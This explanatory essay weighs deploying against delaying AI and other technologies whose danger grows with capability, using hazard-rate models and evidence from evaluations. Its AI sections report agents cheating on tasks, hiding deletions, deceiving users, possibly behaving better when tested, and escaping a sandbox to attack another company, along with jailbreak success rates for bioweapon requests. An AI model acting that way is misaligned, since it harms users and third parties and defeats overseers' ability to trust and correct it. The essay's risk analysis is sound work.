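# Deploy now or delay: decisions across generations about technologies that grow more dangerous as they grow more capable

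## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

Some technologies can do more good and more harm as they improve. Methods that help biologists design vaccines can also help somebody design a virus, and an AI system able to run long research projects unaided would be harder to stop if it began working against its owners. People who control such a technology must decide when to deploy it widely. If they deploy it now, they get the benefits immediately but accept the current danger. If they wait, researchers have time to make it safer, but people go without the benefits in the meantime, and some may die of diseases it would have cured.

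*Capability* is how much a technology can do, for good or harm. *Development* is building and improving the technology, and *deployment* is putting it into wide use. A developer can finish a system without deploying it, and much of the disagreement about delay depends on this distinction.

This decision differs from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits because its worst outcome, an *existential catastrophe*, could never be corrected. The term means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite the common claim that technological progress has raised the chance of such a catastrophe, chiefly through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI. Most of the recent work on timing focuses on AI.

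In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years of better health. The patient might also wait, in the hope that a more skilful surgeon becomes available. Critics of AI development often liken it instead to Russian roulette, a gamble that a sane person declines. Bostrom objects that declining to develop AI is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a sufficiently advanced AI might cure.

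That much seems right, and it rules out treating delay as harmless. The analogy fits less well in another respect, because a heart patient decides only about his own life, while whoever deploys a dangerous technology decides for everyone else too, including people not yet born.

### The options

"Deploy" and "delay" are loose words, and delay in particular covers several policies with quite different effects.

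The simplest course is to deploy at once, releasing each new version as soon as it works.

Another option is to develop the technology but delay its deployment. In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best strategy is to build the system quickly, then pause for a while before releasing it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He reasons that safety researchers learn much more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. They can run it under controlled conditions, probe it for failures and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. However, a finished system can still cause harm before it is deployed, because its developer may keep using it internally.

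Developers can also slow down, so that each level of capability arrives later. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting and policy group AI Futures Project, describes several ways to force AI companies to do this. In one, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research done in the open, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

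A pause goes further by stopping improvement for a time, while existing systems stay in service. The AI Futures Project treats a pause as a stopgap until regulators have something better in place, and would apply it to the models companies use internally as well as those they sell. A pause may last for a fixed period or until a condition is met. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants the second kind, with no training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. If that condition is never met, the pause never ends. Bostrom counts this among the ways a pause can go wrong. Another is that a pause comes too early, looks pointless, and leaves people less willing to stop later, when stopping would help.

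Finally, governments could ban the technology. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty they propose would have no end date. But on Bostrom's reading, they seem to favour building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) eventually, so even this ban may be a very long delay.

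People use these labels inconsistently. The AI Futures Project describes its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as one where the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The news site Semafor described the same plan as a temporary pause on frontier AI research. It is usually safer to ask what a proposal would stop, for how long, and what would restart it.

### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

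Comparing these options requires adding up the danger over time. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Cumulative hazard* is the hazard rate added up over a period.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a convenient example. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month and stays there for a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the year is slightly lower, because each month's 1 percent applies only if the world has come through the months before. For a cumulative hazard H the formula is

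P = 1 − e^(−H),

and with H = 0.12 it gives about 11 percent.

The gap between 12 and 11 percent hardly matters over a year, but the gap between cumulative hazard and probability does matter over longer periods. Ten years at 1 percent a month give a cumulative hazard of 1.2, which can't be a probability because it exceeds 1. The formula converts it to a probability of about 70 percent. It can also convert a probability into a cumulative hazard. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent if companies go at full speed through the 18 months after AI fully automates software engineering. Gan converts this into a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which would be nearly 8 percent a month if spread evenly over the 18 months.

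The same arithmetic applies to the whole future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use X for the hazard rate summed over all time, so the probability of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). If X is finite, humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely. If the hazard rate settles at any constant level above zero, X is infinite and that chance is zero. A small permanent risk therefore makes eventual catastrophe as certain as a large one does, though the catastrophe may take much longer to happen.

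### State risk and step risk

*State risk* builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. *Step risk*, which some authors call transition risk, arises once, when the world moves to a new level. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. Unless somebody learns to deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen.

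Slowing down affects the two kinds of hazard differently. Suppose a technology must pass through ten levels of capability. Living with it carries a state hazard of 0.2 percent a month, which for simplicity is the same at every level. Each move up a level adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, whenever it happens.

If developers spend six months at each level, the ten levels take 60 months. State risk contributes 60 × 0.002 = 0.12 and step risk contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. The total of 0.22 corresponds to a probability of about 20 percent.

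If they instead spend twelve months at each level, state risk doubles to 0.24, because people live with the technology at each level for twice as long. Step risk is still 0.10, because there are still ten steps. The total is 0.34, and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 29 percent.

Going slowly is worse on these numbers, but they leave out the reason for doing it, which is *safety progress*, the rate at which research and experience lower the danger at a given level of capability. If the extra five years of research halve both kinds of hazard on average, the total for the slow climb falls to 0.17, or about 16 percent, which is lower than for the fast one. The two are level when research cuts the hazards by a little over a third, so delay reduces the total risk only if people use the time to cut them by more than that.

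A pause is the extreme case. As Gan points out, step hazard disappears while a pause lasts, since nobody is moving to a new level, but state hazard continues. Setting safety progress aside, the options compare like this:

| Option | Benefits | State risk | Step risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy at once | Arrive soonest | Full, from wide use | Comes at full pace |
| Develop, hold back deployment | Wait for release | From internal use only | Training still adds it; release does not yet |
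| Slow development | Later gains arrive late | Lasts longer at each level | Same total, spread out |
| Pause for a fixed time | Existing ones continue | Continues at the present level | None until the pause ends |
| Ban | Only what the ban permits | Continues for what remains in use | None while the ban holds |

How much danger a developer avoids by holding back deployment depends on which step is dangerous, and the models differ on this. In Gan's model, the dangerous step is training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, so the developer takes the risk before any customer uses the product. In Bostrom's simplest models, there is a single launch, and any catastrophe happens then. A developer who builds a system and locks it away therefore avoids nearly all the danger in Bostrom's models, but perhaps little of it in Gan's.

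There is a similar disagreement over which kind of risk AI poses. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Gan includes both kinds, arguing that a deployed model can act against its developers' intentions and has more chances to do so the longer it is in use. If all the danger comes from the steps, slowing down adds nothing to the danger from AI itself, and its drawbacks are the delayed benefits and the other hazards people face while they wait. If much of the danger comes from having powerful models around, slowing down also adds to the danger it is meant to reduce.

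The claim that pace leaves step risk unchanged is an assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that dangerous experiments may be worse when laboratories run them at the same time than in sequence. If so, hurrying raises the step risk too.

### Generations, discounting and whose welfare counts

The word "generation" has two senses in this debate. In one, it refers to old and young people who are alive at the same time. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, the old have reason to want earlier deployment because they are more likely to die during a delay, while the young and healthy can wait longer.

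In the other sense, generations are groups of people whose lifetimes don't overlap, such as those alive today and those born after everyone now living has died. The later generation has no say in the decision, and its existence may depend on it.

A *discount rate* is the percentage by which a decision-maker reduces the weight of a benefit or harm for each year it is delayed. At 3 percent, the middle value in Bostrom's calculations, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year of life today.

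On a *person-affecting view*, only effects on particular people count, and in the models of timing those people are the ones alive now. Deaths from ordinary causes then weigh heavily against delay, because some of those people die during each year of waiting.

On an *impersonal view*, the welfare of possible future people also counts, whoever they turn out to be. Existential catastrophe then becomes the central concern, because it would kill everyone now living and prevent all of those future lives.

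Bostrom's 2026 calculations take the person-affecting view throughout, so the results concern people now alive. In a note to the online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that judging which timeline is best all things considered would require taking other important factors into account. Readers who quote his results as a general case for speed are claiming more than he did.

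### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The time to choose among these options may be short. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is about right, developers spend half as long at each level of capability as they used to. That shortens exposure to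 state risk, but it also halves the time for safety research before the next level, unless AI speeds up that research as well. Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary.

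## Whether danger does rise with capability

The choice between deploying a technology now and delaying it is hard only if greater capability brings greater danger. If the technology became safer as it improved, developers could continue without weighing its benefits against its dangers. The premise that danger rises with capability contains three claims, though people often treat it as one, and for AI the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

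The claim that danger rises with capability can mean three things. It can mean that a more capable technology does more harm when it fails (*severity*), which some formal models assume by making damage proportional to productivity. It can mean that a more capable technology fails more often (*likelihood*), whether through an accident or, in the case of AI, because a system acts against its owners' intentions. It can also mean that more people become able to do serious harm on purpose as the technology improves (*access*).

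The harm one accident can do, the frequency of accidents, and the number of people who can use a technology can each rise without the other two rising. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, carried about 40 passengers, and an Airbus A380 can carry more than 500. One crash can therefore kill far more people than in the 1950s, but crashes have become much rarer and only trained crews fly the aircraft.

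A disaster can also become more likely without becoming more severe. Early nuclear bombers took hours to reach their targets, and commanders could call them back. The Minuteman missile, which the United States put into service in 1962, launches within minutes of an order and cannot be recalled, so there is less time to discover that a warning is false. In November 1979, a training exercise fed into American warning computers by mistake looked like a full-scale Soviet attack, and officers had only minutes to work out what had happened. Faster missiles would have raised the chance of an accidental war even if nuclear bombs had grown no bigger and no new country had acquired them.

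A fall in price alone may widen access. When more laboratories can afford to make DNA, more people can recreate a known virus, though the virus is no deadlier than before and a careful laboratory is no more likely to have an accident.

The claims interact, however, and greater severity can raise the hazard rate even if failures become no more likely. Suppose that a technology fails 100 times a year and that one failure in a million causes an existential catastrophe. The hazard rate is 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent a year. If better versions raise the share of catastrophic failures to one in a thousand, the same 100 failures produce a hazard rate of 10 percent a year. If engineers then cut failures to ten a year, the hazard rate falls to 1 percent, still a hundred times the original rate.

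Deliberate misuse adds a separate risk. If 1,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the annual risk from misuse is 0.1 percent. With 100,000 such people, it rises to about 10 percent, even if the average person is no more malicious.

### Four risk profiles

A technology's *risk profile* is the way its danger changes over time and with capability. Four shapes cover most of the cases people raise in this debate.

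Pathogen engineering comes closest to a steady rise in danger. In 2002 virologists at Stony Brook University in New York reported that they had built infectious poliovirus, whose genome is about 7,500 letters long, from synthetic DNA. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a genome of about 212,000 letters. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used a synthetic virus as a weapon, so only the potential harm has risen. Defences have also improved, and in 2020 companies produced Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year. Whether the net danger has risen depends on whether attackers or defenders gained more, which genome lengths don't measure.

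Some measures of the danger from nuclear weapons rose and then fell, as some economists expect of technological danger in general. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons of TNT. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, over 3,000 times as powerful, but both superpowers later moved to smaller warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to a little over 12,000 by 2025. Governments chose to have fewer warheads although they could still build more, and they could reverse that choice. The number of countries with nuclear weapons, however, has risen from five in 1964 to nine now.

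Civil aviation became safer as the industry gained experience. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed between 1968 and 1977, and about a 1 in 13.7 million chance between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell roughly 39-fold while aircraft became larger and air traffic grew greatly. This improvement depended on crashes, after which investigators recovered the wreckage, worked out what had gone wrong and had manufacturers change the design. Because this method requires people to be left to investigate, it can help avoid a first existential catastrophe only if they learn from smaller failures that resemble it.

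Danger can also jump at a threshold, as it does with infectious disease. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. While R is below 1, a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, counting the first. That is two cases at R = 0.5, five at 0.8 and ten at 0.9. Once R exceeds 1, the formula no longer applies, because the disease can keep spreading until too few people are left to infect. In 2012 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam reported that a few mutations let an H5N1 bird flu virus pass through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for humans. This small change moved the virus across the threshold, at least in ferrets, so years of small outbreaks that died out on their own would have been poor evidence of what the altered virus could do.

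Advocates of speed tend to expect AI to follow the pattern of aviation, while those who favor delay tend to worry about a threshold. Evaluators have tested enough models to provide some evidence on each of the three claims.

### How much harm a failure could do

The evidence is strongest for severity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that offensive cyber ability advanced rapidly between April and December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two recent OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run of the institute's hardest simulated attack, while an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Ability is the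 right thing to measure for severity because a model that can break into a well-protected network can do more damage than one that can't, whether it acts on its own or on somebody's instructions.

Reviews of Anthropic's safety case also suggest, though less directly, that danger rises with capability. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well, and did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently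 rule out misalignment. Their conclusions are informed opinion, based on a fairly light review that drew only on Anthropic's internal report.

If they are right, the main protection will weaken as the models improve. A model with bad aims is a nuisance while it is incapable but could cause a catastrophe once it becomes capable, so another safeguard must replace incapacity. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also based its case for calling the risk low partly on what the models could not yet do.

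METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, both overstepped its instructions and deceived people. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. Some incidents came close in severity to what an agent would need for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which copies of a model run outside their owners' control. But the agents appeared far from able to keep such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down, and none effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence.

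That gap looks like a threshold, similar to R = 1 for a disease. Below it, people can switch off a misbehaving agent and learn from the episode, but above it they may not be able to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen slightly. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports. It kept the risk from AI that automates AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models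 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether more capable models misbehave more often

The likelihood of a catastrophic AI failure is harder to judge because none has happened. Researchers instead count small failures and hope these are informative. The most common measure is how often models cheat, which means reaching a goal through a shortcut the task was not meant to allow.

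An early experiment suggested that cheating rises with capability. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to hack the game in 36 percent of its runs. Its successor, o3, hacked it in 88 percent, for example by editing the file that recorded the board. The comparison covers two models from one company, both now old, in a game they could win only by cheating.

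Newer and broader results do not show the same pattern. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, covers 20 models on ordinary tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. In one, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. These are some of the rates that Gray Swan and Faisal give:

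| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models in the world, cheated least, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older and weaker model, cheated most. If capability by itself caused cheating, the order should be closer to the reverse.

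Differences in how companies train their models could explain much of the table, so it is too early to conclude that capability makes models behave better. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Gemini 4 Neon, also among the strongest models, cheated ten times as often as Astra. The estimates are also rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

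AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reaches a similar view from different tests. AISI researchers used an automated monitor to search records of cybersecurity tasks for actions that broke the rules. Every model they examined sometimes tried to cheat, and they saw no clear trend with capability. They attribute much of the variation to training, including training intended to make models behave well.

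The real trend could be worse than the measured one for two reasons. First, better models may cheat in ways that monitors miss, and AISI treats its own figures as lower bounds. Asking the models is not a reliable check, because they did not consistently report their cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Second, models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better, which Anthropic concedes may be more widespread than it believes. Both effects would probably be largest in the most capable models, which also have the best scores. Nobody knows how large the effects are, so they are a reason to doubt the favourable results but not evidence that misbehaviour is rising.

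Total harm could rise even if the rate of cheating holds steady or falls. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Opus models fell from 14.1 percent to 4.1 percent in one version, a factor of about 3.4. If each instance of cheating by the newer model did more than 3.4 times as much harm on average, the expected harm per run would have gone up. Even if the harm per instance stayed the same, total harm would have gone up if customers ran the newer model more than 3.4 times as often. AISI makes the general point that the consequences could grow even if the rate does not.

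Comparing the editing of a chess board with an incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how the harm can grow. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Their aim was as petty as winning a chess game, but they were capable enough to attack another company in pursuit of it.

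### How many people could misuse it

For access, the main question is whether AI gives dangerous abilities to people who would otherwise lack them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biological work. Amodei adds that Anthropic has detected and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a potential attempt is far from a finished weapon. Still, they suggest that the models are becoming useful to people with little training and that some of those people are seeking help with bioweapons.

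Developers have more control here than over severity, since they can train a model to refuse and block requests. Gray Swan measures how often its attacks get past those defences. For biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9 percent chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance after 24 tries against Astra and 11 against Neon. Real attempts are not independent. A company may close the account of someone who keeps trying, but Faisal reports that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

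Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download and run them, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have. Once such a model is capable enough to be dangerous, attackers are limited mainly by the cost of running it and by whatever else they need, such as materials and laboratory skill.

For AI, the claim about severity is well supported, but the claim about likelihood is disputed. Support for the claim about access falls between the two. Greater capability probably does put serious harm within reach of more people, but how many can use it depends heavily on safeguards and on who releases the models. To argue that AI is following aviation's path, a developer would have to show that the frequency of failures is falling faster than their severity is rising. The cheating rates provide evidence about frequency, but nobody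 has yet measured the change in severity.

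## Whether slower progress lowers the total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slower technological progress is often not the safer course, even if danger rises with capability. Their argument is about technology in general, with AI as one case. They measure risk as the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens, rather than the probability of one in the next decade or two. By that measure, a slowdown can raise the risk even while the danger is still growing.

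### Hazard multiplied by time

The December 2024 version of their paper starts with a very simple world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. "Technology" covers everything people know how to do that affects the danger, so one level may include both the ability to engineer viruses and the vaccines that protect against them. The hazard rate can rise or fall from one level to the next but never reaches zero. The world passes through the levels in a fixed order, and only its speed can change.

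Instead of adding up the hazard year by year, one can go level by level, multiplying the hazard rate at each level by the time the world spends there. If A is the level of technology, h(A) the hazard rate at that level and v(A) the speed at which the world passes through it, the cumulative hazard is

X = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ [h(A) / v(A)] dA.

The two integrals are equal because crossing a small stretch of technology dA at speed v takes dA/v years. Moving faster through one level of technology reduces that level's contribution to the total risk and leaves the other contributions unchanged, so faster progress cannot raise the total.

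Suppose the world takes 50 years to pass through the dangerous levels of technology, at a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, and is practically safe afterwards. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, which gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. If the passage takes 25 years at the same annual rate, the cumulative hazard is 0.25 and the chance falls to 22 percent.

The people who live through a faster passage may not be the ones who benefit from it. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is 0.5 percent a year on the first half of the levels and 2 percent on the second half, and that each half takes 25 years. The chance of catastrophe is then 12 percent in the first 25 years and 46 percent over all 50. Doubling the speed fits the whole passage into 25 years and cuts its total risk to 27 percent, but it also raises the risk over those first 25 years from 12 percent to 27. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner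 point out, someone concerned about the near future can therefore favour delay in this model, even though speed is better for distant generations.

The result also depends on developers continuing to make progress. If they rush through the safer half in 12.5 years and then slow down, spending 37.5 years on the dangerous half, the risk rises from 46 percent under steady progress to 56 percent.

### Why stopping for good would fail

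Permanent stagnation, the extreme case of slow progress, keeps the hazard rate constant, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. At 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent after one century and 95 percent after three. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky". Going backwards would help only temporarily. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was probably lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear stand-offs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in catastrophe.

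The *time-of-perils hypothesis* is the view that the hazard rate will eventually fall towards zero, fast enough for humanity to last. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have each argued that humanity has recently become able to destroy itself and will be much safer if it survives the present period. If they are right, faster progress ends the dangerous period sooner. If the hazard rate never falls, a catastrophe will eventually happen at almost any speed of progress. So someone who cares only about whether a catastrophe ever happens has a reason to speed up progress and none to slow it down.

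That is a strong argument against stopping permanently, which few people propose, but a much weaker one against a pause. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary from a business newsletter, treats it as an argument against pauses in general. In their main example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a ten-year pause adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, and even after a permanent stop, the chance of catastrophe would take nearly 700 years to reach 50 percent. The pause lowers the total risk if people use it to reduce the later cumulative hazard by more than 0.01.

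### Why richer societies might become safer

Proponents of the time-of-perils hypothesis need a reason to expect the danger to fall, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner take theirs from environmental economics. A *Kuznets curve* describes something that gets worse and then better as a society grows richer. Air pollution is the usual example, since countries put up with it for the sake of growth while they are poor and pay to clean it up once they are rich. Existential risk might follow the same path, because rich people gain less from buying more and have more to lose by dying.

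In their model, people keep a share x of what they could consume and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous production method or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

h = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. Unless people respond, each advance makes the world more dangerous. But suppose technology doubles what people could consume, and they keep consuming the same amount and spend the whole gain on safety. Then x halves, and the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(α−β). With α = 1 and β = 2, it halves too.

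How much people choose to spend on safety depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate that people accept eventually falls in proportion to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption. With γ = 1.5, which the two economists take as a central estimate from the literature, a society that becomes four times as rich accepts half the hazard rate. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because at exactly 1 the hazard rate falls too slowly for its total over time to be finite, and below 1 it levels off above zero.

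With these values, 2 percent growth and a 2 percent discount rate, the hazard rate rises for about another 25 years and then falls. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65 percent. Leaping ten years ahead adds only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes just ten years with a risk of a little over 0.1 percent each. The formula gives a long-run decline of about 0.4 percent a year, so the hazard rate takes about 170 years to halve, and over nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak.

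The argument holds even if a planner gives the distant future very little weight, as a 2 percent discount rate does. The prospect of faster growth also makes survival more valuable, so people have reason to give up more for safety before the growth arrives.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard falls because richer people restrict dangerous technologies more severely, and those restrictions can include bans on deployment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. Their model supports developing technology quickly and, once society is rich enough, being strict about which technologies to use.

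*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data, including rising consumption of health services, seem consistent with people buying more safety as they grow richer. However, health spending is weak evidence that societies will pay enough to prevent extinction, because someone who pays for a heart operation gets most of the benefit, while someone who pays to prevent extinction shares it with everyone alive and everyone who might live later.

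The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the time of perils, but faults Aschenbrenner's 2020 model for tying danger to consumption when technology plausibly drives the worst risks. The 2024 model answers this objection as he stated it by tying danger to technology. But its conclusion depends on β being larger than α, meaning that safety measures can outpace the danger, and nobody has measured either number for AI.

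### When safety follows the calendar

All of this assumes that safety improves with technology or wealth, but it might instead improve with time, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own result in which the hazard rate is A × x. Here x is now an index of safety policy, and it falls as (1 + t)^(−2) whatever happens to A. Technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^k, so the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2).

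With k = 0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5). Its total over all time is 2, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. With k = 1.5, technology advances faster and the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5). This rate also falls over time, but its total by time T is 2√(1 + T) − 2, which grows without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Legislation, court cases and treaty negotiations take time, and some experiments can't go faster because researchers have to wait for the effects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, and that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) extend their economic model of regulation so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but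 is less likely to at larger scales. In this model, expanding slowly gives people longer to fix the technology while it is still easy to fix.

Safety research probably depends on both time and technology, since researchers also learn from working with more capable systems. Gan examines a rule that slows development by reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. In the scenario with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, the rule raises that risk by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, but lowers it by 15 to 71 points if the research works, across ten versions of how it might reduce danger. These figures seem to favour slowing down, but they rest on forecasters' judgements, and some of the benefit comes from giving safety researchers more computing power rather than from the slower pace.

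The best time to delay a technology is before it reaches dangerous levels of capability. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one participant suggests that humanity may be at the foot of a "risk mountain", with little danger now and a very high peak ahead. Suppose the hazard rate is now 0.1 percent a year and further progress carries a cumulative hazard of 1. A year's delay adds 0.001 to the total, so it is worthwhile if the year's preparation reduces the hazard of further progress by more than 0.1 percent. Near the peak, with a hazard rate of 2 percent a year and the same cumulative hazard still to come, the reduction would have to be more than 2 percent.

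### Step risk and rushed experiments

Step risk weakens the case for speed, because it does not build up while people stay at one level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the step hazard per year as proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress and the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the hazard responds to it. The hazard per level is then proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ = 1, as in the economist Charles Jones's models, speed does not change the total step risk. If ζ = 2, as when running dangerous experiments together makes each one riskier, doubling the speed doubles the total. If ζ = 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by about 30 percent.

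If all the danger comes from taking new steps in developing a technology, stopping permanently is the safest course because developers never take the later steps. Slowing down is a poor substitute if they eventually take them all anyway.

When both state risk and step risk are present, there may be a speed that minimizes the total. Suppose that at today's speed state risk contributes 0.4 to the cumulative hazard and step risk 0.1, and that ζ = 2. At v times today's speed the total is 0.4/v + 0.1v. It is 0.5 now, falls to a minimum of 0.4 at double speed, and is back to 0.5 at four times today's speed. If state risk instead contributes 0.1 and step risk 0.4, the total is 0.1/v + 0.4v, which reaches its minimum of 0.4 at half today's speed.

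In the abstract of the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage of the revision quoted by 2PM, they explain that rushed experiments can make this rate finite, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. It could still be lower than today's rate. Faster progress raises consumption and lowers risk until growth reaches the risk-minimising rate, after which people have to trade consumption against safety. We can't tell from the theory which side of that rate AI developers are on without estimates of state and step risk.

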